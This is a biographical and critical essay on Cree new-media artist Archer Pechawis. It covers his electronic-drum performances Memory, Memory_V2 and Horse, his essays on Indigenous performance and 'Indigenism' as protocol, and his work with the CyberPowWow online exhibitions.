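# Archer Pechawis: Cree performance and new-media artist

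## Who Archer Pechawis is and how his career developed

Archer Pechawis is a performance and new-media artist of Cree and European ancestry, born in Alert Bay, British Columbia, in 1963. He also makes films, writes, curates, builds websites and teaches at York University in Toronto. He is a member of Mistawasis Nêhiyawak, a First Nation in Saskatchewan. "First Nation" is the usual Canadian term for an Indigenous people or community that is neither Inuit nor Métis. Nēhiyawak is the Plains Cree people's name for themselves. Since the 1990s his main subject has been how Plains Cree culture and digital technology meet, most visibly in *Memory*, *Memory_V2* and *Horse*, performances for which he put electronics into hand drums.

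Pechawis appears in discussions of AI mainly because in 2018 he wrote the Cree section of "Making Kin with the Machines", an essay on how Indigenous peoples might relate to AI. Montalvo Arts Center, which hosted him as a resident artist in May and June 2023, lists him as a member of Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme on how to integrate Indigenous knowledge and AI systems. He came to the subject as an artist who had spent some thirty years performing with machines and thinking about them.

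Curators usually place Pechawis in new-media art, which is made with digital technology such as samplers, video, websites and virtual spaces, and often shown through it. The label is loose, and Jason Ryle, then director of the imagineNATIVE Film + Media Arts Festival in Toronto, lists "digital art" and "electronic art" as other names for it in his foreword to Loft and Swanson's *Coded Territories*, a 2014 collection of essays by Indigenous artists. Ryle argues that the practice is less new than its name suggests, because Indigenous artists took up glass beads when those were a novelty and have done the same with hard drives. Steven Loft, one of the editors, describes Indigenous new-media work as an outgrowth of older visual and oral traditions, especially storytelling.

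Pechawis makes the same point as a joke. A photograph of him in the book is captioned "with traditional Plains Cree hand tool", and the caption credits another artist with the tool's Haida markings. The portrait on York University's profile page *Archer Pechawis* shows his face half hidden behind a Mac laptop, presumably the same tool, with a Haida sun mask stuck over the Apple logo.

### Early life and first work

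Pechawis has published little about his childhood. In "Indigenism", his chapter in *Coded Territories*, he writes that he grew up without the Cree language and met no traditional concepts until he was fourteen, when his mother first took him to a sweat lodge, a prayer ceremony held in a small closed structure filled with steam from heated stones. He describes his life since then as an effort to understand his place as a Cree man and a person of mixed descent. Much later, when he wrote the chapter, he was studying Cree on Tuesday and Thursday evenings in an online class taught by a grandmother named Margaret. He had hoped for something like this when he first thought about computers and traditional culture in the 1990s.

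His ancestry also explains his choice of subject. He writes that as a younger man he thought digital technology and traditional Plains Cree culture were the most dissimilar parts of his inheritance. He calls them the "two solitudes" of his being, a phrase Canadians normally use for English and French Canadians. He meant the electronic drum, which he first imagined in 1994, to reconcile the two.

Pechawis has made solo performances since 1984, according to Storm Spirits' *Archer Pechawis*, a page from an online exhibition series of Indigenous art. From the start he also worked with Native youth, at first teaching them juggling and theatre. On the Storm Spirits page he calls himself a "media-integrated performing artist" and says he uses audio, video and computers in performances that usually concern Native issues. He sometimes performs just for fun, he says, but not often. He lists his other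 occupations as "First Nations Stand-Up Essayist", webmonkey and MC.

In 2002 the Toronto performance-art organisation FADO presented Pechawis as a Vancouver artist. In his statement from that year, on FADO's page *Archer Pechawis*, he says he is preoccupied with "transitional Cree culture", which he defines as "the place where Cree culture meets the onrush of millennial technology". He compares his performances to temporary road maps of that place. By calling the culture "transitional", he describes it as current and still changing.

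### Vancouver after the Oka Crisis

His documented career took shape at grunt gallery, an artist-run centre in Vancouver. According to the gallery, he started there in 1991 as technical director and curator in the performance programme, and was associate curator of the First Nations Performance Series (1992), the Two Spirit Series (1993) and Halfbred (1995). Many Indigenous people in North America use "two-spirit" for gender and sexual identities outside the European pattern.

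He also performed. The grunt gallery archive lists him in the cabaret that opened the 1992 series on 10 September, in *Return of the Metal Queen* in May 1993, and in *PLAY* in the autumn of 1994. It credits only him for *Halfbred*, an evening held on 27 May 1995.

These were unusually busy years for Indigenous performance in the city, and Pechawis later wrote an account of them. It begins with the Oka Crisis, a land dispute between Mohawk people and the town of Oka, Quebec, which lasted from 11 July to 26 September 1990 and in which one person died. In "Indigenism", he describes it as the first well-publicised violent conflict between First Nations and the Canadian government in the late twentieth century. He lists his "own post-Oka rage" among the motives for the electronic drum.

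In *New Traditions*, an essay on Indigenous performance art in Vancouver after 1990, Pechawis argues that Oka did much to create the scene he worked in. He also attributes it to the five-hundredth anniversary, in 1992, of Columbus's landing and to a series of conflicts within British Columbia, including the Duffey Lake Road blockade, the armed standoff at Gustafsen Lake and the long argument over land claims. Together these put First Nations concerns on the public agenda, and galleries responded. After decades of lobbying for access to public art institutions, he writes, Indians were suddenly "hot". The grunt and Pitt galleries, and to a lesser extent the Western Front, programmed fifteen artists he names, including himself.

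He worked at one of those galleries, so he was not a detached observer, but the archive supports his account of how much was happening. The 1992 series alone ran for eleven evenings and involved fourteen First Nations artists.

Pechawis's essay in the online collection *INDIANacts* is undated. A cataloguer at the University of Saskatchewan guessed 2012, which looks about ten years too late. Pechawis writes of "the dawn of a new millennium" and refers to an artist who died in September 2006 as still working. The essay probably dates from around the time of Indian Acts, an event Pechawis took part in, which grunt gallery lists for 29 November to 1 December 2002.

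### The artist as "cultural cryptographer"

*New Traditions* is mainly about how Indigenous artists perform for mixed audiences. Native and non-Native spectators in a Vancouver gallery will weigh the same material differently, so an artist presenting something meant for the Native spectators has to consider who else is watching. Pechawis calls such an artist a "cultural cryptographer", someone who encodes a work so that members of different communities can each receive it. How much spectators get from the work depends on what they already know. The Native audience is also mixed, since the city's Indigenous residents come from many nations.

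He more or less tests the idea on two performances, which he treats as the two extremes of First Nations feeling after Oka. He calls the first "an implosion of grief" and the second "an explosion of rage".

Ahasiw Maskegon-Iskwew, a Cree and French Canadian artist from northern Alberta, gave the first at grunt gallery in 1992. He set up five small, uncovered tipis, each with eagle feathers hanging at its centre. He began by projecting slides of an incident during the Oka standoff, when a white mob at LaSalle, near Montreal, threw rocks at a convoy of Mohawk women, children and elders leaving the Kahnawake reserve. Pechawis notes that some seventy police officers looked on and did nothing. Maskegon-Iskwew smeared mud over the images. Then he sat in each tipi in turn, took down a feather and sewed it to his chest. The gesture echoed the Sundance, a Plains ceremony in which some dancers pierce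 the skin of the chest. At the end he gave the spectators tools and had them scrape a raw moose hide together outside.

The reaction was strong, especially among First Nations people in the room, some of whom thought the performance a sacrilege. Pechawis accepts that the artist crossed a line by showing a likeness of a sacred ceremony, but asks, without answering, whether doing so in a secular space might have created "a new ritual of protest". He is surer about the ending, which he finds redemptive because a mixed audience had to work side by side.

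This performance fits the cryptographer idea best, because anyone could see a man sewing feathers to his skin, but only spectators who knew the Sundance could see what he was quoting. It also complicates the idea, because encoding a work does not protect the people who can read the code, and here those people had the most reason to be offended.

The painter Lawrence Paul Yuxweluptun presented the second performance, *An Indian Act Shooting the Indian Act*, in Britain in 1997. The Indian Act is the Canadian statute that governs Indian status and reserves. Yuxweluptun shot copies of it at one site in the south of England and another in the north, first with a rifle and then with three shotguns. In his artist's statement, he called the performance a symbolic attempt to extinguish Canadian colonial supremacy over Aboriginal people. Pechawis admires the economy with which Yuxweluptun took an old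 figure of white fear, the angry Indian with a gun, and had him shoot a document.

This performance uses very little code. The audience was almost entirely non-Native, and the message was plain. Pechawis still wonders what white English spectators could take from an attack on a law unknown in their country. He answers that the performance worked as political strategy because it taught them about their own complicity and embarrassed the Canadian government. That may be so, but he cites no reactions from spectators or officials. On his evidence, Indigenous people in Canada understood the piece best. They heard about the shooting second-hand and mostly laughed in approval, and theirs is the only response he reports.

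His legal history is also shaky. He traces the Indian Act to the British North America Act, which he says was "first enacted" as the Royal Proclamation of 1763, but these are three separate instruments. The Proclamation set out British policy on Indigenous lands. The British North America Act created the Canadian federation in 1867 and gave its parliament authority over "Indians", and that parliament passed the Indian Act in 1876. The British connection he needs for his argument still exists, but it is indirect.

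Pechawis values a freedom in both artists that he thinks performance art has because it is marginal. He argues that performance artists can look at the condition of Native people without apology because they don't have to please a market or hold a mass audience.

### Websites, theatre and film

Pechawis wrote about Yuxweluptun's performance and produced a CD-ROM documenting it. He spent much of his time on work of this kind from the mid-1990s. He took part in CyberPowWow, an early series of online exhibitions of Indigenous art, and founded All Nations Media, an Aboriginal-owned web design studio with offices in Vancouver and Toronto. He built sites for the Mohawk performance poet Janet Marie Rogers, for grunt's magazine *brunt*, and for the online projects *The Medicine Project* and *Beat Nation*. He also worked as a freelance computer technician for Vancouver arts organisations. By the time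 of his later writing about technology, he had coded web pages and repaired machines for a living.

His best-documented theatre credit is from 2004, when he and Christoph Runne created a three-projector video design for *The River-Home*, a performance by the company Full Circle. Music is a regular part of his own performances. He sings his own songs in *Memory*, and the cellist Cris Derksen plays in *Horse*.

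He also continued to curate. In 2006 he and fellow curators Daina Warren and Tania Willard drew on grunt gallery's archives to make the online project *First Vision*, according to the gallery's *foreword and site credits* (2008). The gallery's page *Archer Pechawis* lists him as both artist and curator for *LIVE at the End of the Century*, and as an artist in the 2001 LIVE performance biennial.

On 8 June 2008, Pechawis performed *Shoot the Indian* at grunt, in a series that gave nine local artists, including Paul Wong and Rebecca Belmore, one day each. His title seems to reverse Yuxweluptun's, making the Indian the target instead of the Act. In April 2012, he contributed to *Ghostkeeper*, the gallery's retrospective of Maskegon-Iskwew.

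His two best-documented prizes are both from imagineNATIVE. In 2007 he won Best New Media, a prize worth $1,000 according to the festival's catalogue (imagineNATIVE, 2007). His biographies list this award but not the work that earned it. In 2009 *Horse*, a ten-minute video version of the performance, won Best Experimental Short, according to its distributor's page (Vtape, *Horse*). His biographies also list grants or awards from the Canada Council and the arts councils of British Columbia and Ontario, and exhibitions in Paris and Moscow.

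### Toronto and York University

On 2 July 2012 Pechawis performed *Our Beautiful Future* at the Toronto Free Gallery, with a poster he had made in Photoshop. He later took part in artist Deanna Bowen's project *Black Drones in the Hive* and discussed his participation in an online talk in April 2021, which the Kitchener-Waterloo Art Gallery announced in *Artist Talk*.

Pechawis has also taught throughout his career. In his early years he taught juggling and theatre, and later he taught digital media and performance in public schools and for the Indigenous Media Arts Group. At the time of the 2021 talk, he belonged to the collective Indigenous Routes and was teaching Native girls to develop video games.

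Pechawis is an assistant professor of Indigenous performance at York University. One York page lists him in both Theatre & Performance Studies and Visual Art & Art History, while another lists only Visual Art & Art History. Neither page is dated, but Montalvo used the same title for him at the time of his 2023 residency.

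## Performances with an electronic drum and a talking horse

Pechawis imagined an electronic drum in 1994 and first played it for an audience three years later. He wanted to sing powwow songs, which singers perform to a drum at large Indigenous gatherings, and add sound bites while he sang. His model was the rap group Public Enemy, whose political, danceable records layer speeches, noise and other people's music. In his chapter for Loft and Swanson, he writes that he wanted to do the same in a way that was "inimitably Aboriginal".

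To make the work, he took tobacco, a customary gift when asking for teaching, to two elders in his community, Bill Lightbown and Harriet Nahanee. He videotaped their answers to his questions about technology and First Nations culture, spirituality and philosophy. Both taught him that technology was perfectly compatible with an Indigenous view of the world. Nahanee, whom he interviewed in December 1996, also told him that people carry their ancestors' souls from birth and that great ideas that feel like their own really come from an ancestor, so the idea for the drum might have come from one of his.

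### *Memory*

For *Memory* (1997), Pechawis built trigger pads, which are sensors that detect a blow, into a hand drum. He connected them to a sampler, a machine that stores and plays back recordings. The connection used MIDI (Musical Instrument Digital Interface), a standard way for electronic instruments to send each other instructions rather than sound. Striking a pad sent the sampler a message specifying a note and its loudness, and the sampler played the recording assigned to that note. Pechawis could bring in another voice by striking a pad while he kept singing.

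Pechawis mainly used audio cassettes of his grandfather, Thomas John Pechawis, drumming and singing, and the interviews in which the two elders discussed what "traditional" means. He also used recordings by Jimi Hendrix, Soundgarden, the O'Jays and the Fugees. He calls the songs he sang himself neo-traditional.

In his statement for the work, Pechawis asks whether a round-dance song, which people dance to in a circle, is still traditional once he has dropped a Motörhead sample into it. He then offers a specimen: "Cum on, feel the noize, heya heya ho". (The first half belongs to the rock band Slade, not Motörhead. "Heya" is the kind of wordless syllable that singers use in many powwow songs.)

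The old material in *Memory* is hard to separate from the electronics. The oldest singing in the performance was probably that of Pechawis's grandfather, taken from a cassette and played through a sampler. The songs Pechawis sang live, over a hide drum, were new.

Although Pechawis had two elders on tape telling him that technology belonged in his culture, he still did not think he had made "a real drum". He used computers every day but thought of them as separate from anything he considered traditional. He also had not looked for teachings about how drums work in ceremony, because it had not occurred to him that his performance was a ceremony.

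### *Memory_V2* and the two kinds of protocol

He has since learned that a drum is a direct line to the spirit world. Before any cultural work begins, someone must "sing in" the spirits, inviting them to take part, and at the end someone must sing them out so they can go home. Pechawis insists that this exchange is literal.

He compares these rules to the ones that govern Internet traffic. Both are called "protocols", and he says the ceremonial ones are just as specific. Ceremonial protocol covers matters such as what to offer, whom to ask and in what order to proceed, while a computing protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between machines. The comparison can be taken further than he takes it. Under TCP, one of the Internet's basic protocols, two computers exchange opening messages before they send any data and signal to each other when they have finished, much as singers invite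 the spirits and later release them. MIDI is also a protocol, so in 1997 Pechawis had followed the electronic rules for his drum without knowing the ceremonial ones.

After that first performance he decided that people should see the elders talking, so he began building a drum that played video. Nahanee died in 2007, while he was still working on it. He waited for what he judged an appropriate time, then asked her family whether he could keep using her voice and image, and they gave their blessing. He used the footage in *Memory_V2*, which he performed at A Space Gallery in Toronto on 17 September 2010.

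By then, Pechawis saw the drum differently. When he struck it, Nahanee, who had died, appeared and spoke, and he concluded that he was calling her from the spirit world, as a ceremonial drummer would. He had "converted a spiritual medium into a digital one" at a gallery performance.

Pechawis attributes the change to playing footage of a dead person, but this explanation is incomplete. If his grandfather was already dead in 1997, as his wording suggests, the first drum had also called up the dead. Video may create a stronger presence than sound alone, but the larger change seems to have been in Pechawis, who had since learned what ceremonial drums are for.

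A performance can't settle whether Nahanee was present in any sense beyond the recording. A spectator who doesn't believe in spirits will see a moving video of a woman who has died. But Pechawis's request to her family mattered whatever the spectator believed, because they could have refused, and by his account he would then have had no right to show her. He had once wondered what to make of Ahasiw Maskegon-Iskwew bringing a likeness of the Sundance into a gallery, and he asked Nahanee's family before doing something similar himself.

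### *Horse*

Pechawis had put a talking animal on stage well before *Horse*, in his 1994 performance *Frequency*. In one scene, according to grunt gallery's *Frequency, video documentation*, a Cree man who has been silent in the back seat of a convertible starts to sing. The driver is so shaken that he pulls over, roars at the sky and vomits. A coyote then appears and speaks "a simple truth", and the performance ends.

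According to Storm Spirits, Pechawis wrote the talking-horse piece for the 2001 Longest Night Festival in Whitehorse and called its text "Talking to My Horse, Whistling the Garry Owen". Candice Hopkins retells the plot in an essay of the same title. In the winter of 1868, the narrator has recently married into the band of the Cheyenne leader Black Kettle and is living in its camp on the Washita River, in what is now Oklahoma. While hunting in mid-November, he meets three antelope and kills two. The third looks at him, says "Soon" and runs off.

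Lieutenant Colonel George Armstrong Custer attacks the camp on the morning of 27 November. One by one, the horses rebel, throw their riders, and bite and kick the soldiers. They save the village, though many of the horses die. Hopkins points out that winning the battle is only a small part of what the horses want. They have arranged the whole event so that the Cheyenne will listen to them.

Their leader then tells the people they have rescued that they will forget what happened, abandon the horses for machines they have made, and afterwards abandon themselves. "You will come to believe that these machines are your relations", the horse says, and predicts that people will alter their bodies and minds to be more like machines and to speak with them. On that day they will lose their kinship with all the animals. The machines will give them no loyalty or love in return, and will never come to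 their aid as the horses have. The speech is hard to reconcile with Pechawis's 2018 argument that machines could be kin.

In fact the attack succeeded. According to the National Park Service's *History & Culture* page on the Washita site, Custer's regiment charged the sleeping camp while the regimental band played "Garry Owen", the Irish tune in Pechawis's title. The soldiers drove people out of their lodges barefoot and half-dressed. They killed Black Kettle, who had tried for years to keep the peace, and his wife, Medicine Woman Later, as the couple tried to cross the river. They took 53 women and children captive.

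The reported number of dead varies. The National Park Service's 2023 brochure *Washita Battlefield* gives 30 to 60 Cheyenne, the agency's *Battlefield Overlook* gives more than 50, and Custer reported the bodies of 103 warriors. He burned the lodges and the winter's food and clothing, then retreated that night as warriors gathered from camps downstream.

General Philip Sheridan, who planned the real campaign, chose winter because the Plains nations' horses would be too weak to be of much use. Custer's men captured 875 ponies and mules, kept 225 and killed the other 650. Pechawis kept the horses' deaths in his story but changed the reason for them.

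### Other versions of the story

In 2002 Pechawis performed *Talking to my Horse* for the Toronto organisation FADO. In the piece, Afghan horses speak to American soldiers, though its title makes it easy to confuse with the Washita story. Pechawis started from a news agency's photograph of American troops on horseback in Afghanistan and a scene in Thomas Berger's novel *Little Big Man* in which the hero's horse warns him, in Cheyenne, that Custer is about to attack.

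The war in Afghanistan had begun only the previous October, and the photograph must have appealed strongly to Pechawis. In his Washita story, a horse foretells that people will give up horses for machines. The photograph showed soldiers from the most heavily mechanised army in the world riding horses because the terrain required it. It also matters that the Afghan horses address the invading soldiers riding them, while the Washita horse addresses people it has just saved.

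The Washita version grew into a performance for voice, drum, video and Cris Derksen's cello. An online version joined Storm Spirits' *Current Exhibition* in June 2008. By then Pechawis was using a "digital drum", a hand drum that played video from a laptop inside it. Audiences may well have first seen the video drum in *Horse*, since *Memory_V2* came two years later, although he had conceived the drum for the elders. He performed *Horse* at the Winnipeg Art Gallery in April 2011. In March 2012 the gallery released a recording of just under nine minutes that Pechawis made with Derksen, which a library cataloguer has since described as a story about "The Horse People and Custard's 7th Calvary".

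Pechawis told Hopkins that *Horse* was a "gift". She found this a peculiar way for an artist to describe his own work because it implies that the piece exists apart from him. She connects the remark with the plot, in which the beasts of burden take charge. Nahanee's teaching offers a simpler explanation, since someone who believes that good ideas come from ancestors would naturally call one a gift.

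### The argument of "Indigenism"

Pechawis once took the horse's speech as a warning against adopting technology. By the time he wrote "Indigenism: Aboriginal World View as Global Protocol", published in 2014, he read it as advice to First Nations to keep their traditional world view while adopting technology, so that they can offer humanity a solution.

The speech only partly supports Pechawis. The line about people abandoning their own selves fits a warning about losing a world view. But the horse never suggests that First Nations will rescue anyone else, and it expects its listeners to fail, since forgetting "is the nature of your kind". Hopkins is closer to the text when she describes an omen of new technologies that nearly cut people off from the natural world. Pechawis's best evidence is that he performs the speech with a laptop inside his drum, so he can hardly mean that people should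 give up laptops.

Pechawis opens the chapter 400,000 years ago with a man who has tried for several evenings to make fire in front of a shrinking crowd, and who finally sets the grass alight. He writes that people who use Google and Facebook imagine they are this man's intellectual heirs, when they are really the gaping onlookers. They have a new technology and almost no idea what will follow from it.

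Pechawis takes the word "Indigenism" from the writer Ward Churchill, who uses it for a synthesis of what land-based peoples around the world have learned over thousands of years and contrasts it with "Eurocentric business as usual". Pechawis applies the idea to engineering. His online Cree class fulfilled an early hope, but he now thinks it more interesting to ask what would happen if people imagined, built and used technology from an Indigenous world view from the start. InterAccess, a Toronto media-arts centre, later included the question among the quotations in *Terra Firma*, a project that ran from 2023 to 2025.

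Pechawis wants a future "in which Indigenism is the protocol", and does not want to graft Aboriginal protocols onto existing methods. To take an example he doesn't use, a company would be grafting if it invited a local elder to bless its new data centre after it had chosen the site, bought the water rights and poured the concrete. Under his approach, obligations to the river and the animals that drink from it would help decide whether and where to build. His list of those who count includes earth, sky, water, plants, animals, humans and spirits, and he asks humans to be humble about their place among them.

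The pun on "protocol" is useful here because a computer that ignores the Internet's protocols can't connect at all, and Pechawis wants Indigenism to be just as binding. But the word "global" suits Internet protocols better than ceremonial ones. An Internet protocol works everywhere because it is the same everywhere and operates regardless of what the data mean. Ceremonial protocols belong to particular peoples and places, as Pechawis himself stresses. If Indigenism is to be a protocol for the whole world, somebody has to decide whose rules it contains and what happens when Cree and Haida practice differ. Churchill's "synthesis" identifies this problem but doesn't solve it. Pechawis also doesn't describe how an engineer would proceed, which Jason Edward Lewis takes up in the same book.

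### The physics, and what the argument needs from it

Pechawis believes that Cree thought and Western science are becoming "dialects of the same mother tongue". As an example, he quotes a lecture by the Blackfoot scholar Leroy Little Bear about an elder who listened to an explanation of the Higgs boson and replied that it was what his people call spirit. Pechawis agrees with the elder, commenting that "it really is that simple".

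Following Little Bear, Pechawis describes the Higgs boson as the particle thought to convert mass to energy and back, which is wrong. Mass and energy are equivalent under Einstein's special relativity, and this equivalence does not depend on the Higgs boson. The particle is a ripple in the Higgs field, and elementary particles such as electrons get their mass by interacting with that field. This interaction accounts for only a small part of the mass of a drum or a horse. Most of it comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside protons and neutrons. Pechawis also calls the boson hypothetical, which was fair when he was consulting his sources in the spring of 2012, but physicists at CERN announced its discovery that July, two years before the book came out.

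He does better with string theory, up to a point. Superstring theory does require ten dimensions, six more than the familiar three of space and one of time. Pechawis proposes that we reconsider the extra six as "potential realms of spirit". But this is an analogy, because a dimension in physics is a direction, like length or width, rather than a place where someone might live. String theorists usually suppose that the extra dimensions are curled up too small to notice. There is no experimental evidence for them, and any such evidence would not show that ancestors live there. This may be to Pechawis's advantage, since a spirit world that depended on string theory would lose its support if physicists dropped the theory.

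Little Bear also claims that physicists rely on mathematics because English is inadequate, and that if they learned Blackfoot or Navajo they could discuss paradoxes that English cannot express. A language may well make some descriptions of nature feel more natural than others. But physicists use mathematics to calculate numbers that they can check against experiments, and a physicist who thought in Blackfoot would need to do the same.

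At the end of the chapter, Pechawis applies the physics to an imagined future. He starts with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic, and an Internet variant that a sufficiently advanced civilisation looks like nature. The variant is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if they are likely to exist. We may be searching for their radio signals while they live inside technologies that we would mistake for forests. Pechawis imagines humanity living this way, with self-sustaining technologies that an observer in orbit would miss. People would draw "limitless power" from the spirit dimensions through their ancestors, and could give up their bodies to live together in a planetary network. He warns that reaching this future might take half a million years and might first require the near or total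 destruction of the habitable world.

In *Horse*, the horse warned that people would remake their bodies and minds to be like machines, so it is strange that Pechawis now looks forward to "trans-humans" who have traded their bodies for a network. He could reply that his network is a living planet and not a machine, but he doesn't make that case. "Limitless power" is also an odd thing to promise in a chapter that asks for profound humility.

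Without the physics, Pechawis can no longer claim in the chapter that science is already confirming the spirit world. He never needed that claim, because his belief rests on the sweat lodge, the elders' teachings and his experience with the drum. Readers who do not share his belief will need other reasons to accept his view of technology, and he could have offered more. He asserts that the human species will not survive unless it changes its approach to life, but gives no evidence that Indigenism would save it.

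His point about design still holds because it does not depend on particles or spirits. Whoever builds a machine decides early whose interests count, and adding a ceremony or a code of ethics later does not easily reverse those decisions. *Memory_V2* is a small example, though he does not present it as one. Before he showed Nahanee's face on the new drum, he asked her family, and the performance depended on their answer.

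## From online exhibitions to AI research with Jason Edward Lewis

Long before he wrote "Indigenism", Pechawis had tried a similar approach on a small scale at CyberPowWow, which held four online exhibitions between 1997 and 2004. He worked there with artists including Jason Edward Lewis, who later became lead author of the 2018 essay on AI and co-director of the Abundant Intelligences research programme.

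Skawennati, a Mohawk artist born in Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, started CyberPowWow. Lewis is a digital artist and programmer of Cherokee, Native Hawaiian and Samoan descent. He studied philosophy and computer science at Stanford and design at the Royal College of Art in London, and now teaches at Concordia University in Montreal. Proulx (2017) writes in *Twenty Years of Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace* that the two first met some months after the second exhibition, in 1999. They later married.

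### How CyberPowWow worked

In *A Chatroom is Worth a Thousand Words*, Skawennati writes that she wanted the project to dispel the myth that Native artists didn't or couldn't use technology, and to claim "a little corner of cyberspace" that they could develop as they liked. She conceived it in 1996 as a project of Nation to Nation, a First Nations artist collective she had co-founded two years earlier.

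CyberPowWow combined a website with a "palace", which took its name from the Palace, a chat program that Time Warner owned. Most chat rooms of the time showed only text. Gaertner (2015) explains in *Indigenous in Cyberspace* that each visitor to the Palace appeared as an avatar, a small picture in an illustrated room, and that visitors' typed remarks appeared in speech balloons. Users could also make their own avatars and rooms, so CyberPowWow commissioned artists to make its rooms. Visitors clicked from one room to the next and talked to whoever was there. One room in the 2001 edition, by the feminist scholar Marilyn Burgess, was titled "Git yer cowgirl avatar here!"

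For the first CyberPowWow, on 5 April 1997, six artists and writers put new work on a website and discussed it in an existing Palace, where strangers kept coming in from other rooms and interrupting. The group decided to build its own Palace, which opened two years later as CyberPowWow 2.

Each launch also took place at "gathering sites", mostly galleries, where people could use a computer, eat and meet each other. Gallery assistants showed them how the software worked. There were two sites in 1997, in Montreal and Saskatoon. By 2004, according to Proulx, twelve organisations in nine Canadian towns and cities were hosting the event. Many Indigenous people could not have attended otherwise. Gaertner cites a 2004 report that 43 percent of Aboriginal communities in Canada still relied on dial-up for household Internet access.

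Gaertner also sees the gathering sites as a reply to the Cree/Métis filmmaker Loretta Todd, who asked in 1996 whether Native people would have created cyberspace. Todd thought they would not have if it was a place to escape the earth and "the mess of humanity". The sites addressed that concern well, but only for a weekend every two or three years. The Palace stayed open between gatherings, when its visitors were presumably alone at their screens.

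Pechawis joined CyberPowWow in April 1999 as one of the eight artists and writers in its second edition (CyberPowWow, 1999). Its biography of him calls the piece his first "online" performance. Rickard, in *First Nation Territory in Cyber Space Declared*, describes him combining a drum with synthesizers while "wailing an old song" learned from a wax recording of his grandfather. This sounds like a version of *Memory*, although Pechawis says his source for that performance was audio cassettes. Someone may have copied the wax recording to tape.

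### CyberPowWow 2K

Pechawis curated the third edition with Skawennati. It opened on 21 April 2001, according to OBORO's *Nation to Nation CyberPowWow2K CPW Goes Global* (2001), and was the first to include non-Native artists and artists from Australia. Its theme was the place where Native meets non-Native. All ten participants, including the two curators, spent the first two weeks of April at the Banff Centre for the Arts in Alberta, installing their work in the Palace. Ahasiw Maskegon-Iskwew, whose tipi performance Pechawis wrote about in *New Traditions*, was also there.

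Lewis was too, and his contribution began with a map. It showed Downieville, the California town of 350 people where he grew up, as large as a capital city, and it put Honolulu in the wrong place. Skawennati explains that the map traced his life and the lives he might have had, since a white family had adopted him as a baby. Further on, visitors found a sliding-tile puzzle of his face. When they moved a tile, they uncovered a line of poetry, and the picture on the tile began to change to a baby photograph, an aerial view of Downieville or a view of Berlin at night.

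Lewis and Pechawis may have met before Banff. According to CyberPowWow's *CPW2K bios*, Lewis had recently founded the Arts Alliance Laboratory in San Francisco, whose web address was aalab.net, and Pechawis had held a residency at "AALab" the previous year. These were probably the same place.

### "Not So Much a Land Claim"

In *Not So Much A Land Claim*, his curatorial essay for the exhibition, Pechawis writes that CyberPowWow's organisers saw the Internet as "a new territory, one that we could help shape from its inception". He places this in a long history of Indigenous people adopting useful technologies, from steel knives to Unix networks. He notes that hundreds of websites already showed "Indian art", but most displayed scanned paintings and photographs of sculpture. CyberPowWow's artists made their work for the Internet, and people could meet inside it.

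By 1996 the Internet's basic protocols were more than a decade old, and Indigenous artists had not been consulted about them, so "from its inception" is too generous. Lewis and Skawennati acknowledged the problem in *Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace*, a 2005 article published by Cultural Survival. They warned against treating even cyberspace as *terra nullius*, the "land belonging to no one" that Europeans invoked when they took Indigenous territory. Earlier builders had given cyberspace a particular logic and purpose, and Pechawis and his colleagues could shape only their own part of the Web from the beginning.

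Visitors to the Palace, whatever their background, could wear avatars that the artists had made. Most of these depicted Native people, some of them real individuals and others romantic images of "traditional Indians". A white visitor in Montreal could therefore spend the evening dressed as an Indian, which many people would ordinarily call cultural appropriation. Pechawis writes that the Palace turned such arguments "upside down". He doesn't explain why, but it must matter that Native hosts had designed the exhibition and were lending out the avatars. He hoped that a space where anyone could be anyone would break down barriers of race and class.

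He did not expect the disguises to last. He writes that conversations with strangers in the Palace often reached a moment of "re-cognition", when a guest had to get to know the other person again. The 2005 article supports this by describing how people at the second edition worked out each other's locations, discovered who was using which avatar and flirted a little. But that audience came largely from the Canadian contemporary art world, and many of them probably knew each other or were at least well disposed to the project. Their good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a less friendly crowd would have used the same avatars.

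Near the end of the essay, Pechawis writes that "we have signed a new treaty", though he names no other party to it. The treaty grants the right to "hunt, fish, dance and make art" at CyberPowWow's three web addresses for as long as the grass grows and the rivers flow. The last phrase echoes the language of treaties between Indigenous nations and colonial governments. In the next paragraph, he says that the treaty is only a symbol, and that CyberPowWow is less a land claim than "a declaration of autonomous Aboriginal space on the Internet".

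The distinction between a claim and a declaration makes sense in British Columbia, where Pechawis had watched the argument over land claims drag on through the 1990s. Someone who makes a land claim asks a government to recognise a right, and may wait decades for an answer. CyberPowWow's organisers made a declaration instead, so they could build their space and invite people in without waiting. Pechawis thought they were secure enough there to welcome non-Native artists as guests.

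The project was only partly autonomous. The organisers chose the artists, theme and avatars without asking anyone's permission, but they depended on Time Warner's software, and someone had to keep paying for the domain names. Skawennati recognised that calling the place a Palace awkwardly suggested royalty and colonialism, but she chose the program because beginners could learn it in minutes and artists could redecorate it.

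### CyberPowWow 04, AbTeC and *Coded Territories*

Lewis discussed Pechawis's treaty three years later, when he and Skawennati curated the last edition, CyberPowWow 04. In *Terra Nullius, Terra Incognito*, he starts from the idea that everyone is an immigrant in cyberspace because it has no native population. He quotes the treaty's lines about hunting and fishing as an example of a freedom that Indigenous people's ancestors did not have when they dealt with European colonisers. But he adds that people still want what they wanted before, with some trying to control the new territory's resources and others trying to share them. He lists censors, corporations, hackers and spammers among the troublemakers.

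According to CyberPowWow, the curators invited Pechawis and four others to make work on the theme of "unnatural resources": data, pixels, bandwidth, computing power, networks, access and attention. Lewis noted that several of these were expanding very fast and asked whether there might eventually be enough for everybody. Attention fits this hope worst, because faster computers do not give people more hours to look at things. Neither the invitation nor the biographies in CyberPowWow's *cpw04 artists* name or describe the piece Pechawis made.

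In 2005 Lewis and Skawennati formalised their work as Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace, or AbTeC, a research and art network. AbTeC grew out of CyberPowWow, from which the founders learned that Native people need "a self-determined place to call home" even on the Internet. In 2008 they bought an island in the online world Second Life and used it as a classroom, gallery and film set. The following year they began the Skins workshops with a high-school class and elders from Kahnawà:ke. Students heard traditional stories, then learned the design and programming needed to turn them into video games. The founders also hoped to train young people to open software firms on reserves, since remoteness matters less in software than in most businesses.

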